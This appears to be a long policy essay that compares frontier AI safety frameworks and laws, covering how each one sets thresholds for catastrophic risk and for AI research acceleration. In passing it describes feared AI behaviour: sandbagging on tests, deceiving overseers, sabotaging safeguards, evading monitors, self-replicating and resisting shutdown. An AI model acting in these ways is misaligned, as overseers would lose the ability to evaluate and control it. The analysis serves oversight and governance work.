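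*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in starting from an AI system's properties. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers estimate how likely each sequence of failures is and how much damage it would do. Nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power station's pumps and valves, so the adapted method starts from four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society it could affect.

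The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system, keeps everything else fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. The aspect can also lie outside the model. For example, existing models might be able to do new kinds of damage if people became worse at telling true claims from false ones. The assessor then looks for interactions between aspects and traces a path from each one to the people it could harm. The assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the assumptions behind each estimate.

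### Why start from properties

The simplest argument for tracking general risk factors is that one factor can contribute to many scenarios. OpenAI tracked autonomy because it would let people run large-scale misuse that adapts to countermeasures, and because a model would need it to steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources. The nine capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list can form 511 combinations (2⁹ − 1, counting single capabilities), and each capability appears in 256 of them. Most of these combinations are probably not serious threats, but a developer that measures long-horizon planning once learns something about every threat that depends on it, including threats its experts have not yet described.

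Tracking general risk factors matters because, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues expected this problem to be worst with highly capable models, which could find creative strategies of their own. Yet developers' processes don't always include looking for new threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because it had no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment.

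In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a response to OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the approach of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" doomed, especially for autonomous replication. The criticism is fair when a developer treats its list of scenarios as complete, but a list of factors can be incomplete too. OpenAI said in 2023 that its own list was almost certainly incomplete, and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns".

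Another argument is that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without directly causing it. The first version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that this definition leaves out indirect and contributing causes. For example, AI could set off an arms race that makes war more likely, or AI-powered misinformation could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions.

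Suppose that over several years, people use models from five companies to spread false claims about public health. An epidemic follows, and thousands of people die because they ignored official advice. No model directly caused these deaths, since the victims made their own decisions. No single model was necessary either, because the other four would have spread much the same claims. Each company could conclude that its model had caused no catastrophe, even if far fewer people would have died if none of the models had existed. A persuasion score avoids this problem because evaluators measure the model's contribution directly, without tracing its effects through years of human decisions.

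This argument supports measuring persuasion more than it supports any particular threshold. Kasirzadeh recommends better analysis of causal chains and a wider range of experts rather than factor scores. She also doubts that anyone could reliably predict long-term indirect effects. Shevlane and colleagues left out "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on wider social and political forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. A persuasion score does not measure how well a society would cope with a persuasive model. Tse and colleagues try to fill this gap by considering societal resilience.

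Tracking factors can also give a developer more warning. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft by a well-resourced attacker, take a long time to build. A developer that follows a graded score across models can start building them before the score becomes alarming. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, and Mowshowitz regretted losing them, even though nearly every new model would have reached at least "medium". He had estimated GPT-4-Turbo, a November 2023 model, at 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy, on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). These were personal guesses, but they let people discuss how quickly each risk was growing.

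### An invented model, scored both ways

Suppose a developer has trained a new model for office work and scores it on OpenAI's 2023 scale.

| Factor | Previous model | New model | Evidence for the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | More than doubles a professional's speed at key attack tasks |
| CBRN | Medium | Medium | Helps specialists, but gives novices little |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Writes about as persuasively as a typical op-ed |
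| Autonomy | Medium | High | Completes open-ended machine learning projects in the developer's own code |

The overall level is "high" because of autonomy. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the developer can continue to develop the model but must protect it against theft and cannot release it until safeguards reduce the autonomy risk to "medium".

Now suppose the same developer uses only two threat scenarios, one in which novices try to grow a known pathogen and another in which an attacker tries to move through a company's defended network. The model gives the novices little help, and in the network scenario it sets off an alert on the third machine. The developer concludes that the model could not substantially contribute to either scenario and releases it without extra safeguards.

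The scenario tests missed the jump in autonomy. A model like this could speed up AI research inside the company before any customer used it. Autonomy would also make the model's average persuasive ability more dangerous, because the model could hold thousands of separate conversations over several months and switch approaches when one failed. A longer list of scenarios could have included both dangers. Karnofsky's tripwires, for example, cover AI research and persuasion.

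The network scenario does give the developer information that the scorecard lacks. The model failed because it set off an alert, so the developer knows that better stealth in the next version would be a serious warning sign, and that the model is more dangerous to companies without such alerts. Another model with the same "medium" cybersecurity score might be slower but stealthier, and complete the attack. The scenario can also help the developer choose a safeguard, such as blocking attempts to move between machines, whereas a "high" autonomy score gives little indication of which tasks to restrict.

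### Objections to scoring by factor

A factor score alone is not tied to a particular harm in the way Meta's scenarios are. OpenAI's written reasons for each level partly address this, and Wisakanto and colleagues go further by tracing each property to the people it could affect. But the more carefully an assessor traces these paths, the more the work resembles writing threat scenarios. The remaining difference is the order of the steps, since an assessor who starts from properties can flag a high score before anyone has finished describing the path to harm.

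General properties such as autonomy are also at least as useful to honest users as virology skills are. Customers pay for autonomy because it saves them work. Safeguards can preserve some of this benefit. OpenAI allowed for restricting a model to trusted users, and NVIDIA can lower a product's score by limiting the product to uses the company has tested. These measures still inconvenience many people who mean no harm.

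General capabilities also tend to rise with every generation, so a developer may face constant alarms. Graded responses help. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out earlier thinking behind Shanghai AI Lab's zones, treats a yellow line as an early warning. Models below it need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous assurance and safety measures, but the developer does not have to stop. Even so, a warning that applies to most models does little to help a developer decide which ones to worry about, as with the persuasion results and NVIDIA's MR5.

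The broadest methods may also leave a developer with too few staff to study each risk well. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that covering more risks usually means studying each in less depth, but they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good reason to begin with a broad search, but a mediocre answer may not be enough to justify delaying a valuable product. OpenAI limited the work in 2023 by studying only four categories in depth. A developer could also run quick tests for all nine of Shevlane and colleagues' capabilities and save the more laborious tests for capabilities whose scores had risen sharply. It still could not study hundreds of combinations, and to choose among them it would need some idea of how each might lead to a catastrophe.

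## Frameworks and laws that combine the two

A developer can use threat scenarios to decide where to set a threshold, and tests of general capabilities to find out whether a model has reached it. Most current frameworks work roughly like this. Nobody can stage an epidemic to see whether a model would help cause one, so evaluators test its abilities in areas such as biology or autonomy, which they can measure in the weeks before a release. They still need threat scenarios to tell which scores are dangerous, because that depends on what people, or the model itself, could do at that level.

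Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. In October 2024, it decided that a model at that level would not need stronger safeguards after all, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation.

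A combined framework is also easier to repair, because the developer can replace a test that has become too easy without changing the scenario, or move the threshold without changing the test if experts find a mistake in the scenario. Its weak point is that somebody has to judge which score corresponds to which scenario, as Meta did when it chose 75% for its simple cyber challenges. A bad judgement there undermines both the test and the scenario.

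### Google's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of the Google DeepMind framework, centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. For an attack that locks a hospital's records for ransom, the model would need to be able to get into the network, move between machines and stay hidden long enough to do the damage.

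However, Google's published CCLs do not list such sets. A model reaches the cyber level when it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is closer to an outcome threshold than a capability threshold, even though Google calls it a capability level.

Google's evaluators run "early warning evaluations" based on the threat scenarios. They also set alert thresholds meant to flag models that might reach a CCL before the next full assessment. For example, if scores on a test typically rise by ten points between assessments, the alert threshold must be at least ten points below the score that corresponds to the CCL. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the CCL and plan a response. They usually add safeguards, but they may instead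 move the alert threshold if they think the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

If a model reaches a CCL, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release. For misuse risks, Google may conclude that releasing the model adds little risk because equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. Google therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but a baseline that shifts with competitors' releases to decide what to do about it. This could allow the risk creep that the Forum warned about.

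In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover "significant" risks that may appear before a model reaches a CCL. The CBRN TCL, one of two so far, has almost the same wording as the corresponding CCL but refers to significant rather than severe harm. A member of the research organisation GovAI, reviewing the update in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the earlier warning but points out that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

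The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its deployment setting and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This is effectively a risk factor, since it specifies no attacker, victim or final harm. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including when the model is used inside the company. Google may also add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The GovAI reviewer considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right, and complains that Google has not made clear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

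Google describes AI research ability in similar terms, as a "cross-cutting risk factor" for several paths to severe harm. Google started with the paths and identified this ability as a risk factor because so many of them had it in common.

### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI moved in the other direction, from the factor scores of its 2023 framework towards threat models. It used the 2025 version to rate Astra "Critical" and is now rewriting the framework again (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

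Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI formally tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. Four closely follow Meta's, which OpenAI credits as an influence: the risk must be plausible, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines two of these more precisely than Meta does. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI judges whether a risk is net new by comparison with the tools available around 2021, without frontier AI.

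The fifth criterion requires the risk to be measurable, meaning that evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. This keeps the list practical, but it can exclude even a serious danger if the tests for it are poor.

Three capabilities qualified as Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI sets out a capability threshold, the harm that could result from reaching it, and the safeguards it requires. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, because this would make terrorist attacks with them more likely. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can complete the engineering process using laboratory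 equipment without human intervention. OpenAI thinks such a model could lead to millions of deaths, and would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Capabilities that failed the criteria but still worried the company became Research Categories:

| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is "High" or "Critical" in a Tracked Category |
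| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use | Overcome it during testing, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Turn it into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the code that restricts it | Require safeguards that withstand this if the model is "High" or "Critical" in a Tracked Category |
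| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone to develop such a weapon undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

This scheme no longer gives the 2023 category of model autonomy a single score. OpenAI tracks one part of it, self-improvement, and has moved the other two, long-range autonomy and replication, to the research list because their threat models were not mature enough. In effect, OpenAI applied a scenario test to an old risk factor and split the factor where the scenarios differed.

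Some entries on the research list still follow factor-based reasoning. Sandbagging, for example, harms nobody directly but makes every other test less trustworthy. OpenAI also addresses one of the combinations of capabilities that its 2023 scoring rule ignored. A model with "High" cyber capability and long-range autonomy might evade the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then be unable to track any of the other risks. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cyber capability.

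### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a narrower purpose. It serves as the framework that California requires and as a public summary of the one expected under the European Union's Code of Practice. It covers four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers much smaller disasters than the 2025 framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage.

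OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each risk except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. The loss-of-control tiers are the most general. At the first tier, a model can reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At the second, it does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many forms of detection. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

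Legal duties have therefore brought back a scale much like the 2023 one for autonomy. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and, unlike with "High" and "Critical", does not attach a fixed response to each one. It reviews the tiers and other evidence, judges the overall remaining risk, and withholds the model if that risk is unacceptable.

### Anthropic's periodic arguments

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. The policy now has four main thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these is for people with basic technical training who want to make known types, and the other is for well-resourced teams that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists to create new types. A third threshold covers the automation of research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

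The remaining threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, combines properties of the model with facts about its use. Anthropic applies it to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic fears that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, but it does not have to identify that catastrophe to apply the threshold. For example, a model used inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model answering questions in a customer's app would have far fewer chances to do this.

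Earlier versions of the policy matched capability levels with lists of required controls, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. It had made a similar change in 2024, when it stopped relying on evaluations chosen in advance because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since described safety cases as a long-term aim.

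The arguments appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. For each threat model, the company presents evidence about its models' capabilities and behaviour, describes the safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve.

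Crossing a threshold in Anthropic's policy now has weaker consequences than it once did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argues that pausing while others continue could leave less careful developers in the lead. It still commits to some safeguards, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, but many of the stricter ones are now recommendations for the whole industry.

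The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could be very expensive. Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably after studying it, mainly because they think the Risk Reports and a new public roadmap of safety goals make the company more transparent. But they note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a model past the research automation threshold and has significant redactions. Since April, the Trust can also request one.

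### Meta and the failure of control

Meta normally starts from a disaster and works backwards, but it found this hard for loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Such a system might do many kinds of damage, and nobody can reliably predict which kind or when. Meta therefore uses the failure of two control mechanisms as its outcomes, rather than listing the final harms. These failures are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour during operation.

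The reason is that many paths to losing control pass through the same few failures. A factory can prepare for fires without listing everything that might start one or everything it might burn, as long as its alarms and sprinklers work. If every path in some group requires at least one of the two mechanisms to fail, then for that group:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(evaluation fails) + P(monitoring fails)

If the first failure has a 2% chance of happening and the second has a 3% chance, the chance of a catastrophe through either one is at most 5%, however many kinds of harm could result. Meta does not calculate such probabilities, but this bound shows why it can learn something useful without predicting the harms. The bound does not cover catastrophes that involve neither failure. Some of these may come from a failure to contain a model or a gradual loss of human skill, both of which Meta has left for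 further research.

Meta still writes scenarios for each failure, such as a model behaving well in tests but differently in use, or disabling the software that monitors it. Evaluators begin with simple checkpoints, such as whether a model can complete a second, conflicting task without doing much worse on its main one. A model that passes a checkpoint faces harder tests, including whether it can do this while evading a monitor. Evaluators also look at propensities, because a model that could deceive its monitors may not be inclined to.

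Meta assumes that a loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, because it thinks it unrealistic to expect an uncontrolled system always to perform as intended. This is plausible if the loss is permanent, but less so for a monitoring failure, which does not directly kill anyone and which engineers might notice and fix within a day. Although Meta is the developer most committed to starting from outcomes, it now tests for general abilities, such as autonomy and awareness of being watched, and treats an intermediate failure as the outcome.

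### The law in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk. The Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to comply, according to its chairs' statement in *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that providers who follow the safety and security chapter must always assess four specified risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses the same four in its governance framework.

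Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. To help them, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists sources of systemic risk separately from the risks themselves. The sources include capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, autonomous operation and long-horizon planning; propensities, such as a tendency to make things up; and affordances, such as the tools a model can use. The law firm BCLP describes the lists as non-exhaustive.

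Under the Code, a provider can therefore start from a biological attack and ask how a model might assist, or start from long-horizon planning and ask what it might make possible. Samwald and colleagues combine the two approaches by asking providers to develop scenarios for each risk they identify and to define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities. The tiers may also include propensities or risk estimates. Providers must repeat assessment and mitigation until every identified risk is acceptable.

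California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how the model contributes to it. Under the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

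The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as four alternatives, but the statute's definition is narrower and requires both the large harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. It would also exclude thousands of separate frauds that each cost a few victims their savings, even if the total passed $1 billion, because no single incident would come close to that amount.

California uses a different measure to decide which models the law covers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law defines what counts as a disaster, but large developers choose the thresholds at which test results indicate a dangerous capability. They must describe these thresholds in a published framework.

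### Which reasoning decides

Combining the approaches could make it hard to tell why a developer reached a decision, or let the developer use whichever reasoning suits it. One way to check for this is with a case where the scenario and the capability support different decisions. Suppose a model can teach novices to produce a known pathogen, and governments then stockpile a vaccine that would keep any outbreak small.

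Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the model is still "High" because it still helps novices to create a known biological threat. OpenAI takes the vaccine into account only afterwards, when it considers how likely severe harm is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under Google's framework, the same model might no longer reach the CCL, which depends on expected harm "at severe scale", but it might reach the lower TCL. Going by the published wording, OpenAI's classification depends on the model's capability and Google's on the estimated harm. The Astra decision fits this reading, since OpenAI rated that model "Critical" because its abilities matched the wording of the threshold, without first having to show that a particular catastrophe would follow.

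The criticism is stronger where companies do not explain their choices. Williams and Freund point out that in February Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy, along with references to cyber operations, without giving a reason. They suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but outsiders have to guess. Google's experts can change an alert threshold based on a judgement they need not publish.

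OpenAI's two frameworks also raise doubt about whether the amount of harm determines the threshold. Its governance framework lowers the definition of severe harm from thousands of deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 deaths, yet the upper two biological tiers repeat the earlier framework's "High" and "Critical" definitions almost word for word. This may be innocent, since a model that helps novices make biological weapons could cause harm on either scale. But if the amount of harm did determine the threshold, OpenAI should at least have explained why such a large change left these tiers nearly the same.

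These are mostly failures to publish reasons, and Meta's purely outcome-led sections have the same problem, since it withholds the details of its scenarios. A combined framework does give a developer more places to leave a judgement unexplained. The most useful remedy would be for developers to state, for each threshold, whether new evidence about the scenario can move it or only new evidence about the model. The documents currently compare as follows:

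| Document | Starting point | Unit of measurement | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Foreseeable paths to severe harm, plus stealth and situational awareness | Test results and expert estimates of uplift and harm | An alert prompts a response plan; a CCL requires a safety case before external release |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Capabilities that pass five criteria | Capability level in each Tracked Category | "High" requires safeguards before release; "Critical" requires them during development |
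| OpenAI, 2026 governance framework | Risk categories linked to legal duties | Capability tiers, except for manipulation | Unacceptable remaining risk blocks release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Threat models | Capabilities, propensities and how people use the model | Reports fall due every three to six months; some thresholds call for added safeguards |
| Meta, loss of control | Failure of evaluation or monitoring | Autonomy, evasion and related propensities | A checkpoint prompts harder tests; a "high" or "critical" rating requires mitigations |
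| EU Code of Practice | Four specified risks and a list of risk sources | Tiers based mainly on capabilities | Unacceptable risk requires further mitigation |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries or property damage from three kinds of conduct | Thresholds that each developer chooses | Training above 10²⁶ operations brings a model under the law |

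## Whether each approach catches AI research acceleration

Faster AI progress contributes to catastrophic risk indirectly. When a model helps researchers find a better training method, the immediate result is a better model, which may be used for harmless work such as fixing spreadsheets. But the extra speed makes every other danger arrive sooner, while the people who run tests, build safeguards and pass laws do not automatically get faster.

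Suppose a developer expects its models to reach its threshold for new biological weapons in two years, and needs 18 months to build defences that would stop a government from stealing the models, which leaves six months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the models reach the threshold in one year and the defences are six months late, even though the developer was right about the biological danger.

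### Progress between evaluations

Evaluation can fall behind in the same way. If AI progress runs at *s* times its old pace and a developer tests its models every *T* months, then

progress between tests = *s* × *T*

measured in months of progress at the old pace. With a three-month cycle and double speed, six months' worth of advance gets through between one round of tests and the next. At five times the old speed, it is 15 months' worth.

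Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the pace of progress with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows 9-fold. If two such years of progress happened in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold. Over three months, it would grow about 1.7-fold at the baseline pace and 3-fold at the doubled pace. A safety margin chosen for 1.7-fold growth may therefore be too small if progress accelerates.

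Anthropic used to test every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It had also recently missed a deadline by three days, according to its policy updates page. The change was sensible at the time, but if AI progress doubled in speed, as much progress would occur between tests as used to occur in a year.

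The same revision also called for a new assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so assessments would come sooner if progress sped up. Under Anthropic's illustrative figures, an assessment would be due after about 7.6 months at the baseline pace and 3.8 months at the doubled pace. At the faster pace, evaluators would have half as long to prepare each round, which is a problem if they also need to invent harder tests.

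Anthropic now reports mainly on a schedule, with a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report can describe the company's position as of up to 30 days before publication, so its evidence may be seven months old when the next one appears. If AI research were moving at twice its earlier pace, those seven months would contain 14 months of progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but the 30 days start only once Anthropic has noticed the change.

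### Four developers' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have some threshold for AI research, but they measure different things.

| Developer | Threshold | Main justification | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Other threats would develop very quickly | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, with public reports |
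| OpenAI, "High" | Equivalent to giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant | New risks could outpace oversight | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The same, plus loss of human control | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | AI progress substantially accelerates, or a model can automate any of its AI research teams | A risk factor shared by several paths to harm | Safety case |
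| Meta | A checkpoint at software tasks of two hours or more; benchmarks saturated within six months | Evaluation could fail | Harder tests, then mitigations if the model is "high" or "critical" |

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

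Anthropic reasons partly from scenarios. Its threshold formally covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, but for now it tests only AI research, because models are strong in that field and it is easier to assess. Anthropic also says that acceleration in AI alone could make all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly", so it treats AI research as a general multiplier of risk.

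OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level has two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is an improvement like the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of this pace. At that rate, three generations of models could pass during a three-month evaluation cycle.

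OpenAI justifies both levels by the risk that new capabilities appear faster than it can identify and control their dangers. This is also a multiplier argument, with little about who would be harmed or how. A company whose rate of progress had exactly doubled would meet Anthropic's condition on speed but remain far below the fivefold increase in OpenAI's "Critical" level.

Google's two Critical Capability Levels for AI research resemble Anthropic's two cases. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. This is less precise than Anthropic's threshold, which uses "double" instead of "substantially". A model reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This is easier to satisfy than Anthropic's version, which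 refers to its entire research staff rather than "any team".

Meta comes closest to justifying its threshold with a scenario. Faster research by itself is hard to fit under Meta's criteria for catastrophic outcomes, because it is not an instant harm or obviously an irreparable one. Meta therefore covers it under loss of control, where one of the outcomes is losing the ability to evaluate models before deployment. Meta's checkpoint is the ability to complete software tasks that take two hours or more. This bar is suitably low for a checkpoint, and is similar to the tasks "taking an expert 2-8 hours" that Anthropic was already using as a benchmark for autonomy in 2024.

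Meta's sign of acceleration is that models saturate new benchmarks within six months of release, scoring so highly that the benchmarks can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. This is directly relevant to Meta's scenario, because evaluators who need a year to build a good test would always be behind. Outsiders can also check it for public benchmarks. But models may saturate a benchmark quickly because it was easy or because companies trained their models for it, and Meta would need to rule out both explanations before concluding that research had accelerated.

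### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic has revised its AI research threshold repeatedly since it introduced one in October 2024.

| Version | Threshold | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development | Rapid advances could outpace evaluation |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress | To specify safeguards for each level |
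| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress is double what it would be without AI's help | Readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean doubled productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As before, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI | AI might only be offsetting a slowdown |

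The entry-level threshold became hard to apply before a model had clearly crossed it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level threshold.

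In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Readers could take this to mean either that the pace of AI progress doubles or that researchers become twice as productive. These conditions are very different, because researchers also need computing power to train models and test their ideas. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress.

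*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how different they are. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year. If progress doubles to 81 times a year while computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27 times. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that experiments and researchers' labour matter about equally for finding better algorithms. In her simple model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

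2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra thinks that after several months at the faster pace, the necessary speed-up in labour might be about tenfold, though she is very uncertain. If her estimate is roughly right, a company could pass OpenAI's "High" level, which concerns help for researchers, long before it met Anthropic's condition on speed.

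The July change is the most contentious because it made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose a company's fastest sustained progress without much AI assistance was 10 points a year on some capability scale. Research then gets harder, and the company would now progress by only 5 points a year without AI, but with AI it still progresses by 10. This is double its progress without AI, as version 3.1 required, but the company has not crossed the threshold in version 3.4 because it is progressing no faster than before.

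Anthropic argues that in this situation progress could continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". It therefore also tightened the wording about the future, from a trend that "could lead" to greater acceleration to one that "seems likely to lead" to it. The revision makes sense if the concern is speed, because models would not reach other thresholds any sooner than usual. But AI would still be responsible for half of the company's progress, which matters a great deal if the models are untrustworthy. Anthropic has to cover that danger with its separate threshold for misaligned AI.

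Awkwardly, version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date covered by Anthropic's August Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says the new wording is harder to parse but fine. He objects to the general habit of changing thresholds. When a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. In November, however, Anthropic declared that it had met the stricter version of the threshold.

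### Are models and companies past the thresholds?

The outside evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its case inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence that came out after the model's release.

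Anthropic's August Risk Report used several kinds of evidence. One was CoBench, a set of problems that Anthropic had met and solved in its own work. A model has to diagnose the root cause of each one. Anthropic excluded problems that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, could already diagnose reliably, and took 85% as the score at which a model might be able to replace its research staff. Mowshowitz gives the results:

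| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 (internal only) | 62.8% |
| Level associated with replacing research staff | 85% |

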